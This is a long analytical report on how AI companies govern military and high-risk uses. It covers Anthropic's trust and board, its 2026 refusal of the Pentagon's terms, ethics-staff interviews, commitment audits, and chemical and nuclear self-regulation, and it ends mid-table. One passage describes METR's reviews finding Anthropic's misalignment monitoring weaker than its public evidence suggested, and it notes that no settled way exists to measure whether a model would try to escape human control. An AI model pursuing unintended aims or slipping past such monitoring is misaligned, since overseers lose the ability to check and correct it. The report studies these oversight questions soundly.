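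The trustees choose four of the board's seven directors, but their control over one designated seat is limited. When they fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and put the matter to a vote of employees. The Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) describes this as a check on the trust. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). If the founders and most employees opposed the trustees, they could keep a director whom the trustees wanted to replace, leaving the trustees in control of only three seats. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together.

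Anthropic's arrangement gives employees a formal vote, which makes a sudden staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board less likely. But it also makes the trust weakest when staff side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

The trust has also been slow to fill its seats. The director Jay Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. By Kingston's count, his departure left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive could break a tie, so for at least five months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

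The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found no limit on how many. They are supposed to be independent of management, but in August one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions, but barring trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove any such doubt.

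Two of the four trustees in office that autumn had advised the government on security matters, which would help them judge a military contract, but they would not normally see one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise Anthropic's leaders and replace directors, and the new directors might then replace the executives.

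Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who say this leaves the company wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. Delaware lets only shareholders sue over a failure to balance profit against the public purpose, so a civilian harmed by a weapon would have no standing to do so. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, a threshold a pension fund could easily meet.

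### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. Its two red lines were that the Pentagon could not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The phrase permits a great deal, because Congress has passed hardly any laws on military AI. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* makes this argument, and discloses that its writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee. The Pentagon held that whoever uses the technology is responsible for using it legally. By late February, Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly agreed to the new standard, and Nolan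 reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms by May.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until 5:01 pm on Friday to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits. Or it might label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for businesses tied to hostile governments. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that Claude was too dangerous for it to buy.

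Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing in part that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". That argument could weaken as the technology improves, but his objection to mass surveillance does not depend on how well Claude works.

Hegseth carried out the second threat. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, dates his formal determination to 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also covered military contractors that used Claude for Pentagon work.

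Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had issued two designations, each on a separate legal ground. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was weighing its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

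The appeals court's ruling makes the next threat of this kind more credible, which raises the cost of refusal (*S* in the earlier inequality) for every other supplier. The court did not have to decide whether Anthropic's red lines were wise.

Anthropic's own losses are hard to measure. The $200 million contract was the most visible, and the company may also have lost sales to military contractors that did not want to keep Claude separate from their Pentagon work. Investors did not seem frightened, since they valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale and the private sale alongside it. The company might have grown even faster without the dispute. A small lab that depended on the Pentagon for most of its revenue could probably not have refused.

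### Who made the decision

The public record suggests that Anthropic's executives made the decision to refuse. Amodei negotiated with Hegseth, delivered the refusal and published the reasons for it. He is also a director, and he may well have consulted the other directors and the trustees, who advise on major decisions. But no public account describes a vote by the directors or any action by the trust. Anthropic did not announce until 14 April, seven weeks after the refusal, that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board.

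The refusal is therefore good evidence that a company can keep a use restriction under severe pressure, but not that a board can make it do so, because as far as outsiders know, the directors only had to agree with Amodei.

The company's structure may still have helped, because Amodei had less reason than most chief executives to fear that investors would replace him. But protection from investors cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's founders also hold voting control and Google signed. Such protection lets a company's leaders follow their own judgement, whether or not they favour signing.

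Another decision from that week is more informative about Anthropic's formal bodies. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, the company dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it had first proved its safety measures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, indicated to Time magazine that the pledge had come to feel like unilateral disarmament. Under Anthropic's existing policy, the board had to approve such changes in consultation with the trust, so the directors presumably agreed. They may have been right, since a pledge that only one developer keeps may do little to improve safety. But the company dropped a promise that its formal bodies were supposed to oversee because of competition, in the same week that its chief executive kept another promise despite pressure from the government.

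### When formal power gets used

None of these bodies is known to have won a lasting victory over a chief executive who had the staff's support, though OpenAI's directors tried. The refusals at Microsoft and Anthropic had the backing of the companies' leaders, so it is unclear how much the formal bodies contributed. A board without staff support can lose even when it has legal authority, but staff support alone is not enough, since Google signed its Pentagon agreement despite the objections of many employees.

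The scope of a power also affects whether anyone uses it. Dismissing a chief executive forces every employee to take sides, whereas delaying a model by a month does not, and few people would resign over it. OpenAI's safety committee may therefore be able to use its narrower power more often than the 2023 board could use its sweeping one. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, sensibly proposes testing any such power by whether it survives a missed revenue target.

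Hegseth also gave Anthropic about three days, so the trustees could hardly have intervened by Friday afternoon. If Amodei had decided to accept, they would have had to learn of it, agree among themselves, replace directors and wait for the new board to overrule him. The nominating committee could have sent one of those replacements to a vote of employees.

A company could avoid this problem by making certain decisions invalid without a body's consent. For example, its charter could bar executives from loosening a limit on military use unless a majority of the independent directors signed the change. Under Anthropic's present arrangement, the executives' decision stands if the trustees do nothing. A consent rule would keep the limit in place until the trustees agreed to change it, so an executive who wanted to meet the Pentagon's deadline would have to persuade them first.

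## Interviews with staff and audits of company promises

A rule that requires somebody's consent works only if that person hears about a project in time. In most companies this depends on employees who rank far below the directors and may have good reasons to keep quiet. Social scientists have interviewed such employees, and other researchers have checked companies' promises against the documents those companies published. These studies cover many more companies than the case histories, but few focus on military contracts.

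### What ethics staff told researchers

In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published an ethnography of "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, the employees whose job is to turn outside criticism of a company into everyday procedures. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, these employees had to answer criticism of basic industry assumptions that their employers still held: that talented people need little regulation, that better technology solves most problems, and that the market should decide what gets built.

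In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations about which company structures helped or hindered responsible AI work. Many described employers that acted only after pressure from journalists or regulators. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for building ethics into products, and found that company policies often had little connection to what product teams did.

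For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and three colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, including people with no official responsibility for ethics. The engineers worked on five continents, at technology companies, non-profits and contractors. The researchers asked them what worried them instead of giving them a list of principles. Their concerns included military use, privacy, advertising and surveillance, and ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Although these engineers were fairly powerful employees, they often could not resolve their concerns.

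None of these researchers drew a random sample. People who volunteer to talk about ethics at work probably care about it more than their colleagues, and may be more frustrated. Those who signed strict confidentiality agreements may have stayed away. Ethics staff also rarely attend the meetings where executives approve a large contract, so they can describe the obstacles they met but not always why management overruled them. The interviews are good evidence that certain obstacles exist, especially where separate research teams heard the same complaints, but weak evidence of how common they are.

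### Obstacles that recur

The most frequent complaint is about launch dates. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around releasing products. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes the same conflict for ethics owners, who had to argue for steps that might slow or stop a launch. Redesigning a product after an early objection might take a team a week, but the same objection just before launch can make the team miss the deadline its managers will judge it on.

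Performance measures add to the problem because ethics workers cannot count the injuries they prevent the way a product manager counts new users. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that their work was hard to quantify in companies that reward people for meeting numerical targets. People interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said that responsible AI work often fell outside their official jobs, so they did it in addition to the work that could get them promoted.

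Reorganisations can undo years of effort by ethics workers who lack formal authority. These workers depend on knowing whom to ask and who owes them a favour, and they lose those contacts when the company moves its teams around. At Microsoft, a reorganisation preceded the closure of the ethics and society team.

Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win over their coworkers one at a time. Many need a senior sponsor and struggle if that sponsor leaves or loses interest. Turner's plan for Google had the same weakness.

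Staff who raise concerns may also damage their careers. Ali and colleagues found that this risk fell on individuals, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. Widder and colleagues found that personal insecurity limited what engineers could do about their concerns. The best-known example is Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) treats the firings as proof of how little freedom such staff have. Google maintains that Gebru resigned, but in either case other employees saw two prominent critics leave within about three months.

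An ethics board that relies on employees to bring it cases may hear only about projects that somebody was willing to risk a promotion over, even if it has excellent members and full legal power. Compulsory referral helps because an engineer who must submit every project of a certain kind is not accusing anyone by submitting one. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses works this way, although somebody still has to recognise that a project belongs in the category.

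### Studies since 2023

Later research mostly supports the earlier findings. For *Power and Play* (2024), researchers had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game designed to start a broad discussion of AI ethics, then asked them to compare that discussion with their usual ones. Differences in power within a team and people's ideas about which topics were within scope both affected who was willing to criticise. An engineer asked to check a model for bias may therefore never ask whether the company should sell it to an army. The researchers thought the game was unlikely to change products directly but might help critics find allies.

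*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in various countries and roles. Women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others, and respondents in general lacked the support they needed to deal with their concerns. If Ali and colleagues are also right, the people most likely to notice a problem are among those who risk most by raising it. The survey cannot show whether these groups see more problems, work on more troubling products or are more willing to report what they see.

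Companies now have more ethics policies than when the first interviews took place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but that progress is uneven and slower than the spread of the technology. This does not show that ethics staff have gained power, since the companies in the earlier interviews often had policies too.

The interviews and surveys all predate the Pentagon's 2026 demands, and few focused on the leading AI labs. Researchers at those labs are much harder to replace than most software engineers, so they may be able to object more safely. They may also have far more money in company shares, which could make them less willing to object.

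### Scoring the promises made to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined them the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the criterion. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

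The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only 17 fits its count of zeros.) Weight security matters for dual-use technology because anyone who steals the weights can ignore every limit the developer has set on their use.

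One criterion, whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, bears directly on internal safeguards. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. Microsoft missed the point although its reviewers of sensitive uses can formally block a project, perhaps because its documents described a different kind of team or gave too little detail. Google earned the point but dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance work five weeks after the cut-off date. The White House commitments did not cover those bans, so a worried engineer could not have learned anything about them even from a perfect score.

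The scores can be too low or too high. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero, even though silence is sometimes sensible in security. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no models that produce sound or images. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

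Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had an average score of 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes advice on carrying out such commitments. But its members are also the richest and most closely watched developers, and might have scored well anyway.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, explaining what they did about it and whether they would have done the same without it. Companies rarely disclose the latter, but it shows whether the commitment constrained them.

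### Grades for governance and whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relied more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies, though not every expert graded every subject. The highest overall grade was a C+.

| Company | Grade for governance and accountability | A weakness that reviewers named anywhere in the index |
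|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Retreated from its promise to pause development |
| OpenAI | C | Leaders can override the group that assesses each model's risks |
| Google DeepMind | C- | Unclear which body could stop a release without the executives |
| Meta | D+ | Board has no specified power over releases |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No published safety framework |
| xAI | F | Nobody has defined authority to make safety decisions |
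| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | No published safety framework |

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so the governance grade is less informative about boards than its name suggests. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, though Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details in other ways. The better policies offered several ways to report a problem, some anonymous, and covered breaches of the company's own safety framework. They were much weaker on what happens after a report, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero on matters such as standards for investigations.

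Reviewers also compared the policies with the companies' records, and found that the two were inconsistent at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta had a reasonable policy but had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. At DeepMind, reviewers pointed to complaints of retaliation and to dissent over military contracts. This fits the interviews, in which employees at companies with well-written principles said they feared for their careers.

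Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. But retaliation would also go unreported at a company where employees were afraid to complain. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume that their official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or gave widely different grades.

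The institute also has its own views about what companies should do. One indicator, outside the governance section, is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement that the institute organised, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A reader who disagrees with the statement has reason to discount that part of the overall grade.

### Auditors with access to private documents

METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic judges its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using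 the internal version of the report.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken as the models improve. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

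Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An audit of published documents, like the two scoring projects, could not have revealed this.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments, though they had worked from a single document. METR had much fuller access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when those conclusions relied on redacted material.

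METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold and judges whether its models have reached it, so an outside opinion is valuable even when the public cannot see all the evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, but it has less to gain than Anthropic from a favourable answer.

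These reviews have also changed what Anthropic writes. During the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR obtained further non-public evidence, and both organizations revised their documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

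Auditors need claims they can check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Promises about customers should be easier to check. An auditor can read a contract to see whether it bans autonomous weapons, and compare two dates to see whether an ethics board saw the contract before it was signed. METR's reviews did not cover such questions, and classified contracts would be harder to check.

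### Ethics washing

Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when it uses ethical language to look responsible without changing what it does. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* argues that technology companies have absorbed ethics into their business strategy. It cites Metcalf, Moss and boyd's finding that "performing, or even showing off" how seriously a company took ethics could count for more than real changes to a product.

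The charge that companies set up ethics boards for publicity is almost impossible to test as a claim about motives, and the motive may not matter much, because a board set up for publicity can still stop a project. A claim about the boards' effects is more useful. Ali and colleagues draw on a distinction from the sociology of organisations between policies that managers adopt but nobody carries out, and policies that staff carry out faithfully without achieving their purpose, as when every team completes an ethics checklist and no product changes. They thought AI ethics was a good candidate for the second problem, which is harder to spot because everyone involved is working hard.

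Company records could show whether ethics review changes projects. Microsoft's reviewers received more than 900 sensitive cases in about five years. If the process were mostly for show, they would have changed few of those projects, or only cheap ones, or mainly when journalists were paying attention. An auditor could take a random sample of the cases, compare each team's original plan with what it released, and report the results without naming customers. The sample would also include successes that news coverage almost always misses.

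The cost of a company's decisions is a rougher test, since a company that only wants to look good should choose gestures that cost little. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of nine actions he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's long reply, which lists decisions that had cost the company money, including its clash with the Pentagon and its support for a Californian safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did. High costs make pure ethics washing unlikely, whoever made the decisions.

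The exchange also illustrates the usual defence of imperfect commitments, that they give staff and critics something to hold a company to. Calvin could quote Anthropic's own policies against it, and Amodei answered in detail and admitted some mistakes. The *AI Safety Index* likewise urges people to hold companies to their word. Google's employees had done so when the company dropped its weapons ban.

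However, Amodei defended Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause, which Calvin and the index's reviewers both criticised, by saying that the company needed flexibility. Anthropic did not restore the promise. Checking promises also works better when they are precise. Axon's board members could show that the company had broken its promise to consult them, but nobody could show that a company had failed to "advance privacy", one of the White House commitments.

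Companies that make specific promises may also attract more criticism than those that make none. The index's reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although Google, OpenAI and xAI had by then accepted broader terms from the Pentagon. The attention was understandable given Anthropic's reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Iran, but executives elsewhere could conclude that it is safer to promise less. Auditors can reduce that incentive by grading a company's promises separately from whether it kept them, so that a company with no limits on military use cannot earn a good mark for never breaking them.

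## Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power: statistical and historical studies

A company that promises little can still benefit from its rivals' promises if the public judges the industry as a whole. Nuclear power companies had this problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and chemical manufacturers had it after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Each industry set up a scheme to police itself. Both industries also handle dual-use technology. Armies used chlorine and phosgene, two common industrial chemicals, as weapons in the First World War, and the equipment that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

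### Free riding

A company free rides when it benefits from a shared good without contributing to it. In the chemical industry, the shared good was the industry's reputation. Gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the disaster hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant could tell one chemical company from another.

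Suppose that 100 equal companies can each spend $1 million on cleaner plants, and that each investment improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $5 million, shared equally among them. If they all pay, each ends up $4 million better off. But a company that doesn't pay saves $1 million and loses only $50,000, so each is tempted to leave the spending to the others. A company with 30 percent of the industry's business would get back $1.5 million from its own investment, so it would pay even if nobody else did. For this reason, King and Lenox expected companies like DuPont to join an industry scheme, and they found that large, well-known companies did join more often.

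A trade association can make its members sign a code, but Lenox (2004) warns in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection) and that members may sign the code without doing the work it requires (moral hazard). Companies can also stay outside the association and still benefit from its lobbying. Nash, who has studied these codes, observes that associations have imposed them only in industries that the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy.

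### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s and required every member to take part. It had ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members graded themselves each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

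King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, could work without formal penalties. American factories have had to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the federal government since 1987, and King and Lenox used ten years of reports from 3,606 chemical plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care owned about a third of the plants.

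The companies that joined were dirtier than average, and in a simple comparison they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a test that removes any lasting differences between companies, in which membership had no significant effect. This second test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but neither test showed any sign that members improved faster.

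The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same ten years. Improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to the companies outside the programme. An association that compared its members only with their own past could have reported great progress without revealing this difference.

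### Companies that choose to join

Because members chose to join, they may have differed from other companies in ways that had nothing to do with the programme. The programme would look worse than it was if companies with the hardest pollution problems joined to learn from others, and better than it was if companies that were going to clean up anyway joined for the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on the plant under study. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local politics might push Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes membership cheaper for the whole company. A Dow plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons unrelated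 to its own pollution. The method fails if Dow also installs its new, cleaner equipment in Louisiana, but that would tend to make membership look more effective than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. The draft, which used fewer plants, had found a smaller increase, and only in some versions of the model. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the final paper found that the programme reduced the average member's pollution.

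A code could make companies pollute more by protecting them from blame. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company can point to the code as evidence that it took care. An internal ethics board that approves nearly everything could protect a company's reputation in the same way.

### Accidents and outside certification

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented about three such accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. But members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 a year per 100 plants, against 1.12), so the benefit depends on the model's estimate that members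 would have had 4.31 without the programme. The result also passes only a lenient test of statistical significance, so the 69 percent figure is much less secure than it appears.

The proposed explanation for the difference between safety and pollution is plausible. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and legal costs, and workers have their own reasons to help. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment to reduce emissions that the law permits. Refusing a lawful military contract is more like cutting pollution, since the company gives up revenue and may get little in return.

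Critics had long blamed the programme's weak results on the lack of outside checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how a campaign group phoned 192 member plants in 1992 to ask nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but the group repeated the survey two years later and found only a quarter of the plants willing and able to give the information.

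In 2002 the association answered King and Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside auditor every three years. Two studies compared members with other chemical plants before and after this change, using methods that account for companies' choice to join. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no discernible effect on accidents.

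These results suggest that an outside auditor is not enough. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have an excellent system for pursuing a modest target. Government rules had also caught up with the programme by then, so the programme had less to add. Certification has worked better elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite studies in which factories certified to ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, reduced their pollution. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credits his research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise", but the later studies offer little evidence that the programme has done so.

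The association also had an outside advisory panel. A former member recalls in *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished it in 2000 and its successor in 2006. Like DeepMind's health panel, the panels lasted only as long as the organisation they advised wanted to keep them.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* explains that they feared a single accident could ruin every company in the industry. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan showed that this fear was reasonable, because it halted a hoped-for revival of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to abandon nuclear power.

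INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. The teams present their findings to the plant's top executives and rate the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The industry's chief executives see one another's ratings at a closed annual meeting, so a bad rating embarrasses a plant's owner in front of peers whose opinion matters. Companies also have a financial interest in one another's plants, because every operator may have to contribute to the compensation after a major accident. The blogger aashishreddy argues that this shared liability was part of the reason for founding INPO. A federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can also order a plant to shut down.

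*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the fullest history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After well over 100 interviews, Rees described safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and INPO as a powerful force in changing them.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's private warnings did not work at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The evidence is unusually good because INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the whole history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's directors in January 1988. Austin, a senior executive of the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC, which later released it under freedom of information law (Austin 1988).

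After an inspection in December 1984, INPO told the company's top two executives that performance was declining and that nobody was holding staff to account. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 INPO sent a team to check on progress, and Pate met the two executives privately. That autumn the rating improved to 4. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive in November.

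Six engineers brought about the shutdown. The company had hired them from General Electric in late 1986 to make its operators more professional. They reported the operators' behaviour to management and, when nothing improved, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency told a hearing in Washington that it had confirmed that operators slept on duty and that their supervisors knew (NRC, 1988). On 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant to close because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Witnesses in the company's own investigation described video games, paper-ball fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

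The NRC did not approve a restart until April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, mostly for changes to the plant and replacement electricity. The fine, though a record, was only $1.25 million. Companies would have had far less to fear from a regulator that could fine them but not close their plants.

INPO had found the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but it warned executives who were part of the problem. Pate's chronology records no briefing of the directors until August 1987. The company's insurer had required it to share every INPO evaluation since 1984, yet Pate's letter mentions no action by the insurer. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown its own assessments to the NRC, and that the NRC closed a plant in one of those cases. Peach Bottom was different, because Pate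 asked the company to show the NRC his letter, and he did so nine months after the shutdown.

INPO became bolder after the plant was closed. In September 1987 it gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. When its team reported more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. Pate then wrote to the directors that the company had punished its operators but nobody at head office, and asked that the insurer and the plant's other owners also see the letter.

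An ethics board that reports only to a chief executive is in much the same position as INPO before the shutdown. The engineers had more success because they could go to an agency with the power to act, but an employee who objects to a lawful military contract has no such agency.

### Secrecy and the missing comparison

INPO keeps its ratings and reports confidential, on the theory that plant staff speak more freely when their comments will not be published. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's reports from a public interest group. People who live near a plant therefore cannot find out whether it has a bad rating, and independent researchers cannot check how often bad ratings lead to repairs. Confidentiality may well make inspections franker, but at Peach Bottom it also let executives ignore the findings without the public knowing.

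How much of the industry's improvement INPO caused is also hard to tell. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that when nearly every company in an industry joins a scheme at the same time, there are no outsiders to compare them with. The improvement could also have come from the NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island, operators' growing experience, or the extra money a plant earns when it runs without interruption. Rees's interviews are good evidence that managers took INPO seriously, but people who took part in a success may overrate their share in it. The case for INPO rests on a good outcome and a believable explanation, which is weaker evidence than the statistical comparisons that count against Responsible Care.

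### Which conditions hold for AI companies

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, think INPO had advantages over Responsible Care because it had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The table compares the main conditions in the three industries.

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and liability | Likely after a disaster, weak after a disputed contract |
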